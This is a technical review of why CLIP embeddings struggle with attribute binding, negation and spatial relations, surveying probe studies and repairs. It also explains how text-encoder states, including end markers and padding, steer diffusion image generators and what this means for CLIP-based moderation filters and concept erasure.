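The spatial proof by Kang and colleagues uses three pictures of the same two objects. The first shares a location with the second and a relation with the third, so it ought to be closer to both than to an unrelated arrangement. Three captions describe these facts. All three are true of the first picture, two are true of the second, and only the remaining one is true of the third. The proof gives each picture a small component made of the captions' embeddings, with a plus sign for a true caption and a minus sign for a false one:

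e₁ = t₁ + t₂ + t₃, e₂ = t₁ + t₂ − t₃, e₃ = −t₁ − t₂ + t₃

If the three caption vectors are perpendicular and equally long, e₁·e₂ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and e₁·e₃ is −1. Reweighting the captions cannot help, because e₃ is always the exact opposite of e₂, and the first picture cannot be close to both. This result comes from the minus signs. If a false caption contributed nothing instead of being subtracted, e₂ would be t₁ + t₂ and e₃ would be t₃, and both products would be positive. As with binding, the contradiction comes from looking for a best point when the conditions require only that the scores be in the right order.

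For negation, the proof takes the embedding of "not a chair" to be the point closest to pictures of everything else and furthest from chairs. If M concepts are spread evenly, that point is directly opposite "chair", and "not a penguin" is directly opposite "penguin". Reversing both vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" have the same cosine as "chair" and "penguin", which is −1/(M − 1). "Not a chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of +1/(M − 1). With 101 concepts the two values are −0.01 and +0.01, so "not a chair" is closer to "penguin" than to "not a penguin", which violates the last condition. This shows that placing a negation directly opposite its concept is a poor model of "not", but it doesn't rule out a less extreme placement.

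An earlier proof in Brody's *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) used a stricter standard, requiring a cosine of exactly 1 between a picture and any true description, and exactly −1 for any false one. "A cat or a dog" is true of both a cat picture and a dog picture, so the vectors for both pictures must point in the same direction as the vector for that caption. The vectors for "a cat" and "a dog" must point that way too, since each caption is true of one of the pictures. But "a dog" is false of the cat picture, so its vector must also point the opposite way. No vector can do both, so no space of this kind can handle "not" and "or" perfectly.

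Brody presents this as a limiting case and leaves open what happens when a cosine slightly below 1 is good enough. If "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular, a caption halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which a threshold of 0.7 would accept. For ten mutually perpendicular alternatives, the highest cosine one vector can have with all of them at once is 0.32. A single vector for a long list of forbidden things therefore matches each item only weakly.

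### The pairing is in the embeddings

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, ran both tests on the same model. A bag of words is a text reduced to the words it contains, without their order. They used three sets of artificial scenes. CLEVR has plain coloured shapes, PUG:SPAR has animals whose attributes correlate with their position on the left or right, and their own PUG:SPARE removes that correlation. For each picture, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Using cosine similarity, it chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, compared with 50% for guessing.

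Koishigarina and colleagues then tested pictures and captions separately with linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a learned weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding while the encoder stays frozen. They trained one probe per object, so the probe for "cube" had to predict the cube's colour regardless of what was beside it. On CLEVR scenes whose compositions were absent from the training data, the probes were right 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings, compared with about 12% for guessing among the eight colours. On the other two datasets, every score was at least 95%.

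High probe scores can be misleading, because an embedding with hundreds of numbers may accidentally preserve traces of which attribute belongs to which object. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from scratch to recognise which attributes were present without assigning them to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% from images and 85% from text. The 100% score from text is therefore less striking than it seems, but the control scored lower for both images and text.

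Another experiment used pictures of many green spheres and red cubes. Half of the pictures also contained one red sphere, which shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres. Without captions, a linear classifier detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects, while comparison with captions stayed at chance. As scenes became more crowded, however, the accuracy of the colour probes fell from about 90% to 60% for images, though it stayed above 80% for text.

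Adding a sixth number to the earlier example shows how both sets of results can be true. Suppose captions store the pairing in the fifth number and pictures store it in the sixth. The picture of a red cube and a blue sphere is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1), its caption is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), and the swapped caption is (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0). A probe can read the pairing from either the picture's numbers or a caption's without error. Yet both captions have a cosine of 0.8 with the picture, because the cosine multiplies the caption's fifth number by the picture's zero. Real CLIP is less clear-cut, but Koishigarina and colleagues found that the cosine between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes was only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three datasets.

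Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vectors for single concepts, such as "red" or "cube", from CLIP's text embeddings. Probes could then no longer name the concepts present (accuracy fell from 100% to 6%), but they still identified whole objects, such as "red cube", 99% of the time. Subtracting the vectors for whole objects made the probes fail at both tasks. The information about which concepts belong together is therefore in the part of the embedding that "red cube" adds beyond "red" plus "cube".

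CLIP does not follow a simple rule for encoding which colour belongs to which shape. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes made entirely of objects held back from training. The predictions usually preserved which colours and shapes were present, but for image embeddings they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned something separate for each combination of colour and shape, so two encoders are unlikely to agree on a new one.

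Other ways of using distances do not solve the problem either. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, published in 2026, tested CLIP on a four-way binding task using cosine similarity, nearest neighbours and local projections. CLIP stayed near or below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Why ordinary training leaves it unaligned

Lo put a number on how little the contrastive loss rewards binding, using a simplified version that compares each picture with one wrong caption at a time. Let π be the share of wrong captions that are exact swaps, and π′ the share that have the same words as the right caption by coincidence. Both are tiny in web data. Compared with a scorer that binds correctly, a scorer that ignores pairing loses at most

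(π + π′) log 2

plus a term that becomes tiny when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. The log 2, about 0.69, is the cost of tossing a coin between a caption and its swap. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words, the whole reward for binding is at most 0.00007. Binding exactly backwards is cheap too, since it raises the loss only by about π times the average margin. That may be why some models score below chance on binding tests.

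Lo also calculated the greatest distance geometrically possible between a caption and its swapped version, given how close both are to a plain list of the same words. In all 18 text encoders, the actual distance was only 25–35% of that maximum.

Contrastive training can produce binding when the data require it. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial two-object scenes and tested them on objects that had never appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half of them before they paired properties correctly in new ones. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training increased from 30% to 40%. In the models that succeeded, products of concept vectors, like the fifth number in the example, described the embeddings well, but sums alone did not. These scenes are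 far tidier than web pictures, and their small vocabulary probably makes near-swaps common in every batch. Still, the result shows that comparing the outputs of two encoders with a cosine does not in itself prevent binding.

Better training might not remove one theoretical limit. For a family of encoders that build a sentence's vector by combining the vectors of its parts, level by level, Lo showed that the difference between a sentence and its swapped version shrinks with each level of nesting. With two parts per level, the difference is 1 at depth one, 0.5 at two and 0.25 at three. In Lo's simulations with 512 dimensions, the noise was about 0.44, so the difference was detectable only at the first two levels. "A man watching a film in which a woman threatens a boy" is already about that deep. The limit does not apply to encoders outside this family.

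### Three repairs

The smallest repair is a linear map. Koishigarina and colleagues kept CLIP frozen and multiplied every text embedding by one learned matrix before taking the cosine. In the example with six numbers, such a matrix moves the caption's fifth number to the sixth place, which raises the right caption's cosine to 1 and lowers the swapped caption's to 0.6. They trained their matrix with the contrastive loss, adding swapped captions to each batch as wrong answers. Accuracy on the test scenes rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

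Gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. On SugarCrepe, a test that pairs real captions with fluent but wrong alternatives, accuracy on the items with swapped words rose from 62% to 74%. The map made single-object recognition slightly worse. For attribute binding, the experiment contradicts Kang and colleagues' conclusion that reprojecting the embeddings could not repair the space. They had reasoned from their proof that both pairings would already be at the same point.

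Kang and colleagues compare every token state of the caption with every patch of the picture, instead of comparing a single vector for each. The results form a grid of 30 by 197 cosines, which they call a dense cosine similarity map. They replace the rows for words such as "left of" and "no" with fixed random patterns, one for each word, because CLIP's own states for these words contribute little useful information. A small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, then turns the grid into a score. About 20,000 examples were enough to train it.

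They compared the maps with ordinary CLIP and with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP whose extra training included captions with shuffled words. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP | Dense maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours of artificial shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| Attributes in photographs (VG-attribution) | 50.0 | 61.8 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
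| Positions of objects (WhatsUp) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 63.7 |
| Positions in COCO photographs | 50.0 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 72.4 |
| Negation in COCO photographs (NegBench) | 25.0 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 48.6 |

The largest gains are in position, which makes sense because the grid preserves where each patch was. A version of the maps trained on artificial scenes scored 62.6% on WhatsUp, and 48.6% without the fixed patterns for relation words. A small network trained on the same data but given only the two pooled embeddings scored 25.4%, so a learned scorer alone was not enough on this test. The repair requires a system to store 197 vectors for each picture instead of one, and accuracy at recognising flower species fell from 67.7% to 43.7% for the version in the table.

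The third repair is to train on hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ from the right one in only a word or two. This raises π in Lo's formula, and of the 18 encoders that Lo measured, NegCLIP used the largest share of the available distance. (It also differed from the others in its data and in how much of the network the extra training changed, so the hard negatives may not deserve all the credit.)

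Scores on the usual tests can exaggerate the benefit. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) compares methods on SugarCrepe and its harder successor, SugarCrepe++. For a picture of a dog chasing a cat, the older test checks whether the model scores "the dog is chasing a cat" higher than "the cat is chasing a dog". The newer test also requires it to score "the cat is being chased by a dog" higher than the wrong caption. One method, DAC-LLM, raised accuracy on the older test's swapped-word items from 62.7% to 74.6% but lowered accuracy on the newer test from 45.7% to 32.2%. The model had apparently become more sensitive to wording without getting better at distinguishing meaning.

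Peleg and colleagues' own method, CLIC, joins two unrelated pictures side by side, swaps a word between their captions to make an incorrect caption, and trains on several correct captions at once. It raised the newer score to 61.5%.

SugarCrepe++ also compares captions with each other, without a picture, which is closer to what a prompt filter does. On the swapped items, the original CLIP passed 25.9% of these text-only comparisons. The version of CLIC that did best with pictures passed 23.1%, and the best result for any method was 47.2%. A change that improves how a model matches text with pictures may therefore not help a filter that compares text with text.

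### Negation in 2026

Negation has improved less than binding, partly because training captions rarely contain it. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of pretraining captions include a negation. People rarely mention what a photograph doesn't show, and when a caption does say "no dog", it still contains the word "dog".

In NegBench, a widely used test, models must find pictures from descriptions with negated parts and choose between captions, some of which are negated. *HANCLIP* (2026) notes that many modern models remain near chance on it, and reports consistent gains from its own training method. Hard negatives made for binding do not help, as NegCLIP, which is trained with them, scored lower on negation than both versions of OpenAI's CLIP in a comparison by Kang and colleagues.

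Handling negation also takes more than one skill. A caption may wrongly deny something the picture shows ("no dog" for a picture of a dog) or correctly say that something is missing ("a dog without a lead"). *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) found that earlier models trained for one of these tasks did poorly on the other, sometimes worse than CLIP without such training.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrieval scores cannot reliably show whether a model has understood a negation. It proposes having a multimodal language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judge the results. The paper also reports evidence of a direction in CLIP's space associated with negation. Shifting embeddings at the time of use made CLIP respond to "no" more appropriately without retraining. As with colours and shapes, CLIP's embeddings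 seem to contain some information that ordinary cosine similarity does not use. *Not Just What's There* similarly adds a module for negation without changing CLIP.

### Rules about roles and absences

Many moderation rules depend on these distinctions. A policy may forbid pictures of a child drinking alcohol but allow a child at a table where adults drink, or forbid a threat but allow a picture of someone stopping one. A filter with one concept vector gives nearly the same score to the forbidden and allowed versions, so no threshold can reliably block one and pass the other. Negation causes both false alarms and misses. "A beach with no naked people" may be flagged because it contains the word "naked", while "a person without clothes" may be missed because it describes nudity by naming clothes.

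Brody's practical suggestion for detecting absences in a finished picture is to have CLIP recognise simple categories one at a time and combine the answers with ordinary program logic. "Alcohol and no warning label" then becomes two checks, and no vector has to represent negation. These checks cannot establish roles, because a harmless scene can contain both a child and wine. Averaging the parts into one query does not solve the problem either. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tried that for scenes with several objects, and the share of searches that found the right picture among the first ten results fell from 23.0% to 9.4%.

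Rules about roles need a control that uses more of the available information. A classifier trained on embeddings can use directions that the cosine with a single word leaves out. The probe results make this promising, especially for prompts, because text embeddings preserved the pairing best. But the classifier's training examples would have to resemble the inputs it is used on. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, estimated directions for concept changes in 46 image encoders and found that a direction from one kind of picture often failed on another. For the change from two to three, every encoder had a consistent direction within each kind of picture (dots, fingers, handwritten digits or spheres), but only 47% of the comparisons between kinds showed a shared direction. CLIP-type models did better than most, but a probe that is 96% accurate on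 coloured cubes could still fail on photographs of people.

A multimodal language model can answer the question directly ("Is the child drinking the wine?"), and Sammani and colleagues note that such models are typically good at simple yes-or-no questions about pictures. Kang and colleagues say they are also orders of magnitude more expensive to run than CLIP. A moderator might therefore use CLIP's cosine similarity to select pictures that contain both a child and alcohol, then use the multimodal model to check only those for whether the child is drinking.

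## What the image generator reads from the text encoder

A filter that compares a prompt with a concept vector reduces the text encoder's output to one number. Developers of image generators have used CLIP in three ways, and the one chosen for Stable Diffusion gives the image generator far more of the encoder's output than such a filter uses.

### Steering by the gradient of a similarity score

In 2021 Ryan Murdock and Katherine Crowson released programs that used CLIP to steer image generators that took no text. At each step, such a program computes the CLIP similarity between the unfinished picture and the prompt. It then works out how to change each pixel to raise that similarity (the gradient) and shifts the picture slightly in that direction. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, write the rule for a diffusion model as

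μ̂ = μ + s Σ ∇ₓ( f(x) · g(c) )

where x is the noisy picture, μ the generator's own estimate of the next, slightly cleaner one, f(x) and g(c) the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the caption, Σ the variance of the noise at that step, and s the guidance scale. Public CLIP models had seen only clean pictures in training, so Nichol and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained a version on noisy ones.

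Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but human raters preferred the pictures made with classifier-free guidance. Converted into win rates, their ratings favour it about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for fit to the caption. The researchers suspect that following CLIP's gradient produced adversarial examples, which score highly with CLIP without matching the caption any better. Anyone who optimises against a CLIP-based filter could exploit the same weakness.

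CLIP guidance can also introduce concepts that developers removed from a generator's training data. OpenAI trained a small version of GLIDE after filtering out images of people and several hate symbols, and its testers never got a recognisable person from the model. When they steered it with a public CLIP trained on unfiltered data, some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery appeared. The same CLIP gave results of about the same quality with an unrelated public diffusion model, so much of the filtered content probably came from CLIP.

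### Generating from a predicted image embedding

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in 2022, used CLIP embeddings directly. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe its two stages. A network called the prior turns the caption y into a plausible CLIP image embedding z, and a diffusion model called the decoder turns z into a picture x:

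P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) P(z | y)

The better of the two priors tested is itself a diffusion model. It takes the caption, the caption's CLIP text embedding and a noisy image embedding, and predicts the clean image embedding. The system generates two candidate image embeddings and keeps the one with the higher dot product with the text embedding. The decoder also receives the caption through a separate text encoder.

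A decoder trained on image embeddings can be given a text embedding directly, without the prior, because the two kinds of embedding share a space, but the results are worse. In a test with small models, skipping the prior gave an FID of 16.55, compared with 7.99 with the prior. A decoder trained on text embeddings from the start scored 9.16. The modality gap is a likely reason for the 16.55, because text embeddings lie in a region that the decoder's training data didn't cover.

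Differences between text embeddings transfer better to images. Ramesh and colleagues turned a photograph of an adult lion into one of a cub by first subtracting the text embedding of the old description from that of the new one. They then rotated the photograph's image embedding part of the way towards this difference and decoded the result. The subtraction cancels what the two captions have in common, including most of the offset between text and image embeddings. This is good evidence that a direction in the shared space can control a concept in a generated picture.

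The decoder's images also revealed content in the embedding that cosine similarity misses. In one photograph, a label reading "iPod" covered part of an apple. CLIP gave the caption "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. The decoder usually generated apples from the same embedding, and never an iPod.

DALL-E 2 handled binding (matching attributes to the right objects) less well. When asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, it mixed up the colours more than GLIDE did. Ramesh and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's embedding does not explicitly tie colours to objects. However, researchers have since used linear probes to recover such pairings from CLIP's image embeddings, so the decoder may have failed to use information that was there.

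### One trained state among 77

*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that Stable Diffusion's generator receives the text encoder's whole sequence of token states, before any projection into the shared space. It does not receive a similarity score or a pooled embedding. The sequence always has 77 positions, filled by a start marker, the word pieces, an end marker and padding. In early versions, the padding is more end markers. Each position holds 768 numbers, so the generator receives 59,136 numbers, compared with 768 in the pooled embedding.

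The contrastive loss directly trains only one of these 77 states, the one at the first end marker, as Zhuang, Hu and Gao note in *Magnet* (2024). *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) calls the role of the other tokens largely implicit. The padding is even less connected to the loss than the words are. It comes after the first end marker and cannot affect that marker's state, so nothing in the padding positions could raise or lower CLIP's loss.

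If a filter in the shared space uses the same encoder as the generator, both depend on the end marker's state. How much this overlap helps the filter depends on how strongly that state affects the picture compared with the states of the words.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the layers through which a concept reaches the picture. Their method, causal tracing, damages the prompt and then repairs one layer at a time:

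1. Generate a picture from a prompt such as "A photo of an apple in a room" and store the output of every layer.
2. Add random noise to the word embedding of "apple", the vector that enters the text encoder's first layer, and generate again. The new picture no longer follows the prompt.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but replace one layer's output with the stored output from the clean run.
4. Compute the CLIP score between the new picture and the original prompt. A high score means that repairing this layer was enough to bring the apple back.

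The study used 168 captions about objects, 560 about artistic styles, 560 about colours, and a further set about actions. People judged pictures from ten prompts per attribute, and the study used their judgments to decide which CLIP scores counted as a recovery.

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Of these 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer restored the attribute, and it did so at the last word piece of the subject. In "Van Gogh", that is the end of "Gogh", the first position where the encoder can combine the whole name. The result held for all four kinds of attribute, and also for the larger CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

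Many of the denoising network's 70 layers could restore an attribute, but which ones did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. Effective layers were most common in the second half of the network.

Restoring a layer shows where a clean signal can produce an effect, but not that the concept is stored only there. Early layers in the text encoder have an advantage in this test because 11 further blocks can spread the repair to later positions, including the end marker and the padding. A repair near the output fixes one token state after the noise has spread to the others. In the denoising network, the test can miss layers that matter. Basu and colleagues found the cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, even though the prompt can enter the network only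 through them. Repairing one of these 16 layers leaves the other 15 with damaged token states.

Basu and colleagues also replaced the text input with noise in every cross-attention layer after the repaired one. Repairing an early layer of the denoising network still brought the object back. The stored output came from a run in which the object was already forming, so it contained part of a picture as well as information from the prompt, but the generator could still finish the object without more text input. This is a problem for erasure methods that change only the text encoder. Basu and colleagues used their own method of this kind to remove Van Gogh's style, but the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced that style.

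### Blocking one word at one layer

Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, studied the same question by blocking information instead of restoring it. In a self-attention layer, each position takes a weighted average over itself and earlier positions. In a prompt such as "a brown boat and a blue cat", they masked an attribute such as "brown" at one layer, so that no position could use it there.

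Masking the attribute at the first layer raised the rate at which it was missing from the picture by 58.5 percentage points, while masking it at a middle layer raised the rate by only 1.0 point. The size of the change in the encoder's output doesn't explain this effect, because masking function words (such as "a" and "and") at the first layer changed the output 8.4 times as much but raised the rate by only 1.5 points. Basu and colleagues had shown that a clean signal in the first layer can be enough. The masking test also shows that later layers rarely make up for the loss of that signal, at least in short prompts that list coloured objects.

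Hong and colleagues then asked whether attention in the first layer shows which attribute belongs to which object. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct pair ("brown" and "boat") gets more attention than a randomly chosen incorrect one ("brown" and "cat"). An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two CLIP text encoders they tested scored 0.980 and 0.965. But English adjectives are usually next to their nouns, and attention tends to be stronger between neighbouring words. When they removed the effect of distance, the AUC fell to 0.648 and 0.624. Comparing only pairs at equal distances gave similar results, 0.634 and 0.658. Most of the apparent binding signal therefore came from how close the words were, and only a modest signal remained.

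Another of their findings concerns the final token states. Concepts mentioned later in a prompt go missing more often, and the states of those words are more evenly spread over their entries. The measure of spread is a normalised entropy,

H = −(1 / log d) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where d is the number of entries in the state and pⱼ is the absolute size of entry j divided by the total over all entries. H is 0 when a single entry holds everything and 1 when all are equally large. In the larger encoder, high entropy went with closeness to the average direction of CLIP's token states. To test for a causal link, Hong and colleagues rotated the concepts' states without changing their lengths. A small rotation towards the average direction raised the rate of missing concepts from 27.3% to 35.7%, and an equal rotation away from it lowered the rate to 22.3%. Random rotations of the same size had almost no effect.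 A concept thus seems to affect the picture partly through how far its state departs from the average.

### The end marker repeats the prompt

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much the end markers matter by swapping them between pairs of prompts such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". They combined the word states of one prompt with the end-marker states of the other, including the padding. Over 3,000 pairs in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pictures matched the prompt that supplied the end markers better, with an average CLIP score of 0.276, against 0.236 for the prompt that supplied the words. The object usually came from the end markers, but a colour from the words sometimes appeared. Yi and colleagues suggest that the end markers determine the overall shape early on, after which a colour can still be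 added but a second object no longer fits.

They also replaced one group of states with zeros. Besides the CLIP score, they used a model that takes the picture and a question such as "a blue bird?" and outputs the probability of "yes".

| States kept, besides the start marker | CLIP score | Question-answering score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words and end markers | 0.311 | 0.900 |
| End markers only | 0.300 | 0.747 |
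| Words only | 0.241 | 0.539 |

Removing the word states has little effect on CLIP score but causes a clear loss on the second measure, which checks attributes and objects one at a time. The end markers matter more on both measures. This is encouraging for filters, because the pooled embedding comes from the first end marker. For ordinary prompts, a filter in the shared space therefore starts with much of the information that steers the picture, even if a single cosine similarity discards most of it.

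The end markers have influence partly because there are so many of them, since a short prompt leaves about 70 positions for them. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words until they filled more of the sequence, the pictures more closely matched the prompt that supplied the words. End markers near the front of the padding also had more effect than later ones.

The start marker receives more than 90% of the cross-attention weight, although it comes before every word and so carries no information about the prompt. Replacing only the end markers' keys, which help determine where attention goes, left the pictures close to the original prompt (0.313, against 0.188 for the other prompt). Replacing only their values, which supply the content, left the pictures about equally close to both prompts (0.254 and 0.263). The end markers therefore affect the picture mainly through their content.

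The text has most of its influence early in generation. When Yi and colleagues removed it from the last 20 of 50 denoising steps, the finished pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.996 with the originals. Removing it from the last 40 steps lowered the similarity to 0.838.

### Why deleting a word may leave its concept

*Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) studied the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion usually draws a man with glasses. Setting only the state of the word "glasses" to zero, or only all the end-marker states, did not remove the glasses. Setting both to zero removed them but also changed other parts of the picture.

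Some invented attention weights show why. This prompt has four words, which leaves 72 positions for end markers. Suppose that, at a patch near the man's eyes, the start marker has a weight of 0.90, "glasses" has 0.02, and each end marker has 0.001. Deleting the word removes its 0.02, but the end markers, whose values also contain information about glasses, still have a combined weight of 72 × 0.001 = 0.072.

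The end markers in early Stable Diffusion are nearly copies of one another. Li and colleagues reduced them to about eight independent directions on average and got almost the same pictures. Deleting a few markers is therefore unlikely to remove a concept from the picture. *TRCE* (2025), a paper on concept erasure, demonstrates this with the prompt "a photo of woman without clothes". Blocking attention to all the end markers produced a clothed woman, but leaving one or two active brought the nudity back.

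In that prompt, the concept of nudity comes from combining "without" with "clothes", and the experiment indicates that the end markers encode the combination. A control that deletes the states of forbidden words would not remove the concept, because no single word in the prompt means "nude". The same encoder failed to make "without glasses" mean no glasses, presumably because captions often describe nudity as "without clothes" but seldom mention missing glasses.

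Colours behave similarly. Zhuang and colleagues encoded prompts with and without a colour word and swapped states between the two versions. For unusual combinations such as "black sheep" and "blue apple", the colour disappeared when the end markers and padding came from the version without it, even though the state of "sheep" or "apple" still came from the version with it. In prompts with two objects, such as a bird and a car, the attention maps of the padding covered both objects. Zhuang and colleagues see this as a cause of colours leaking from one object to another.

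Changing the word states still gives some control over the picture. Zhuang and colleagues corrected the state of each object's noun by adding a vector for its own colour and subtracting vectors for the others. This raised the share of objects with the right colour from 59.1% to 74.0% in a manual check, with the end markers unchanged. A control that edits the prompt's representation to remove a concept therefore has to address both the words and the end markers.

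### Padding in later generators

Padding matters less in some later generators. *Padding Tone* (2025) tested six systems, none from Stable Diffusion's first series, by replacing parts of the encoded prompt with padding from a blank one. In Stable Diffusion 2, replacing the padding hardly changed the pictures, and the padding alone produced almost nothing related to the prompt. The first end marker remained important. On its own, it gave a CLIP score of 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. In the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. It is unclear why padding carries so much more of the prompt in the first series. One possible reason is that early Stable Diffusion pads with the end marker, which CLIP's training turns into a summary of the prompt.

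Padding did carry meaning in the model by Rombach and colleagues, who trained the text encoder together with the generator. In that training, unlike in CLIP's, the quality of the generated picture could affect what the encoder put in the padding.

In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the padding contains little information when it leaves the text encoder but gains more during generation, because the attention layers update the token states along with the picture. Cross-attention leaves the token states fixed. To isolate the padding's effect in FLUX, *Padding Tone* replaced the prompt's own tokens with blank padding before every attention layer and kept only the padding that had been processed with the prompt. The resulting pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 with the originals, compared with 0.46 for pictures made from blank padding alone. The pictures made with the processed padding tended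 to preserve visual features and style rather than the full meaning of the prompt.

The tracing and swapping experiments mostly used Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, which rely on cross-attention. In a generator like FLUX, a control that inspects or edits the text encoder's output acts only on the initial token states.

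## Generators trained with different text encoders

Stable Diffusion worked well with CLIP's text encoder, but its denoising network also learned from captioned pictures, so it might have learned to use any encoder that preserves a prompt's meaning. Researchers have tested this by training the same generator several times and changing only the encoder. Generators follow prompts well even with encoders trained only on text, so language control does not require contrastive pretraining. It is less clear whether CLIP is a better or worse choice than a language model. A 2026 experiment also measured how much the encoder affects the share of unsafe pictures.

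### Imagen's comparison

The first prominent comparison was *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), from Google's Imagen team. The team trained some diffusion models with CLIP's text encoder and others with T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, keeping both encoders frozen. On captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the two versions had similar FID and CLIP scores. On DrawBench, the team's own set of 200 harder prompts, human raters preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL in all 11 categories, which included counting, spatial relations and misspelt words.

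T5-XXL's encoder has 4.6 billion parameters, many times more than CLIP's, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. Size mattered, since larger T5 encoders gave better pictures and enlarging the encoder helped more than enlarging the denoising network. The experiment leaves open whether text-only training works better than contrastive training at equal size, but it shows that a generator can learn what words look like from its own captioned images.

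### Encoders in current generators

Developers first combined the two kinds of encoder and then moved to language models that also accept pictures.

| Generator | Year | Text encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | T5-XXL, with a pooled embedding from CLIP |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL |
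| LongCat-Image | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 2026 | Qwen3-VL |

*DiT-Reward* (2026) describes how Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large combines its three encoders. The model joins the two CLIP encoders' token states side by side, pads them to the width of T5's, and puts them in one sequence with T5's token states. The two pooled CLIP embeddings, 2,048 numbers in all, enter separately, together with information about the denoising step.

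Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, instead of a CLIP text encoder. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for this choice: Qwen2.5-VL's language and visual spaces are already aligned, it is still a strong language model, and it can take a picture as input, which makes image editing possible. LongCat-Image uses the 7-billion-parameter version of the same encoder. Its developers also stopped giving the generator a pooled text embedding because the gain was negligible, according to the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025). Qwen-Image-2.0 takes its input from a frozen Qwen3-VL and accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens, compared with CLIP's 77. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) cites several other recent generators that use vision-language models as text encoders.

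Contrastive training still has an indirect influence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the Qwen2.5-VL developers first trained its image encoder with a CLIP-style objective, then trained the encoder and the language model together to answer questions about pictures. A text prompt bypasses the image encoder, but it passes through a language model that was trained to work with that encoder's output. The pipeline for Qwen-Image-2.0 also uses CLIP to filter training data, discarding pictures that have low similarity to their captions.

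In early Stable Diffusion, a safety filter in CLIP's shared space could check the output of the same encoder that steered the picture. The filter would lose this advantage with Qwen-Image, which uses a different encoder to steer the picture.

### Twelve encoders with one generator

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, training 27 generators with 12 text encoders. Every generator had the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2 and about 870 million parameters, and learned from the same 46 million pictures. Each encoder stayed frozen, and one linear layer converted its token states to the width that cross-attention required.

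Most of the text encoders were decoder-only language models, which learn by predicting the next word piece from the earlier ones. T5 instead has a separate encoder in which each position can use the whole text.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the generators on the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench, which are labelled with the skills they test. They scored each picture with VQAScore, the probability that OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4o answers "yes" when asked whether the picture matches the prompt. Repeated scoring changed the results by at most 0.003.

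| Text encoder | Layers used | All prompts | Comparison | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | last | 0.622 | 0.522 | 0.480 |
| T5-XXL | last | 0.741 | 0.717 | 0.599 |
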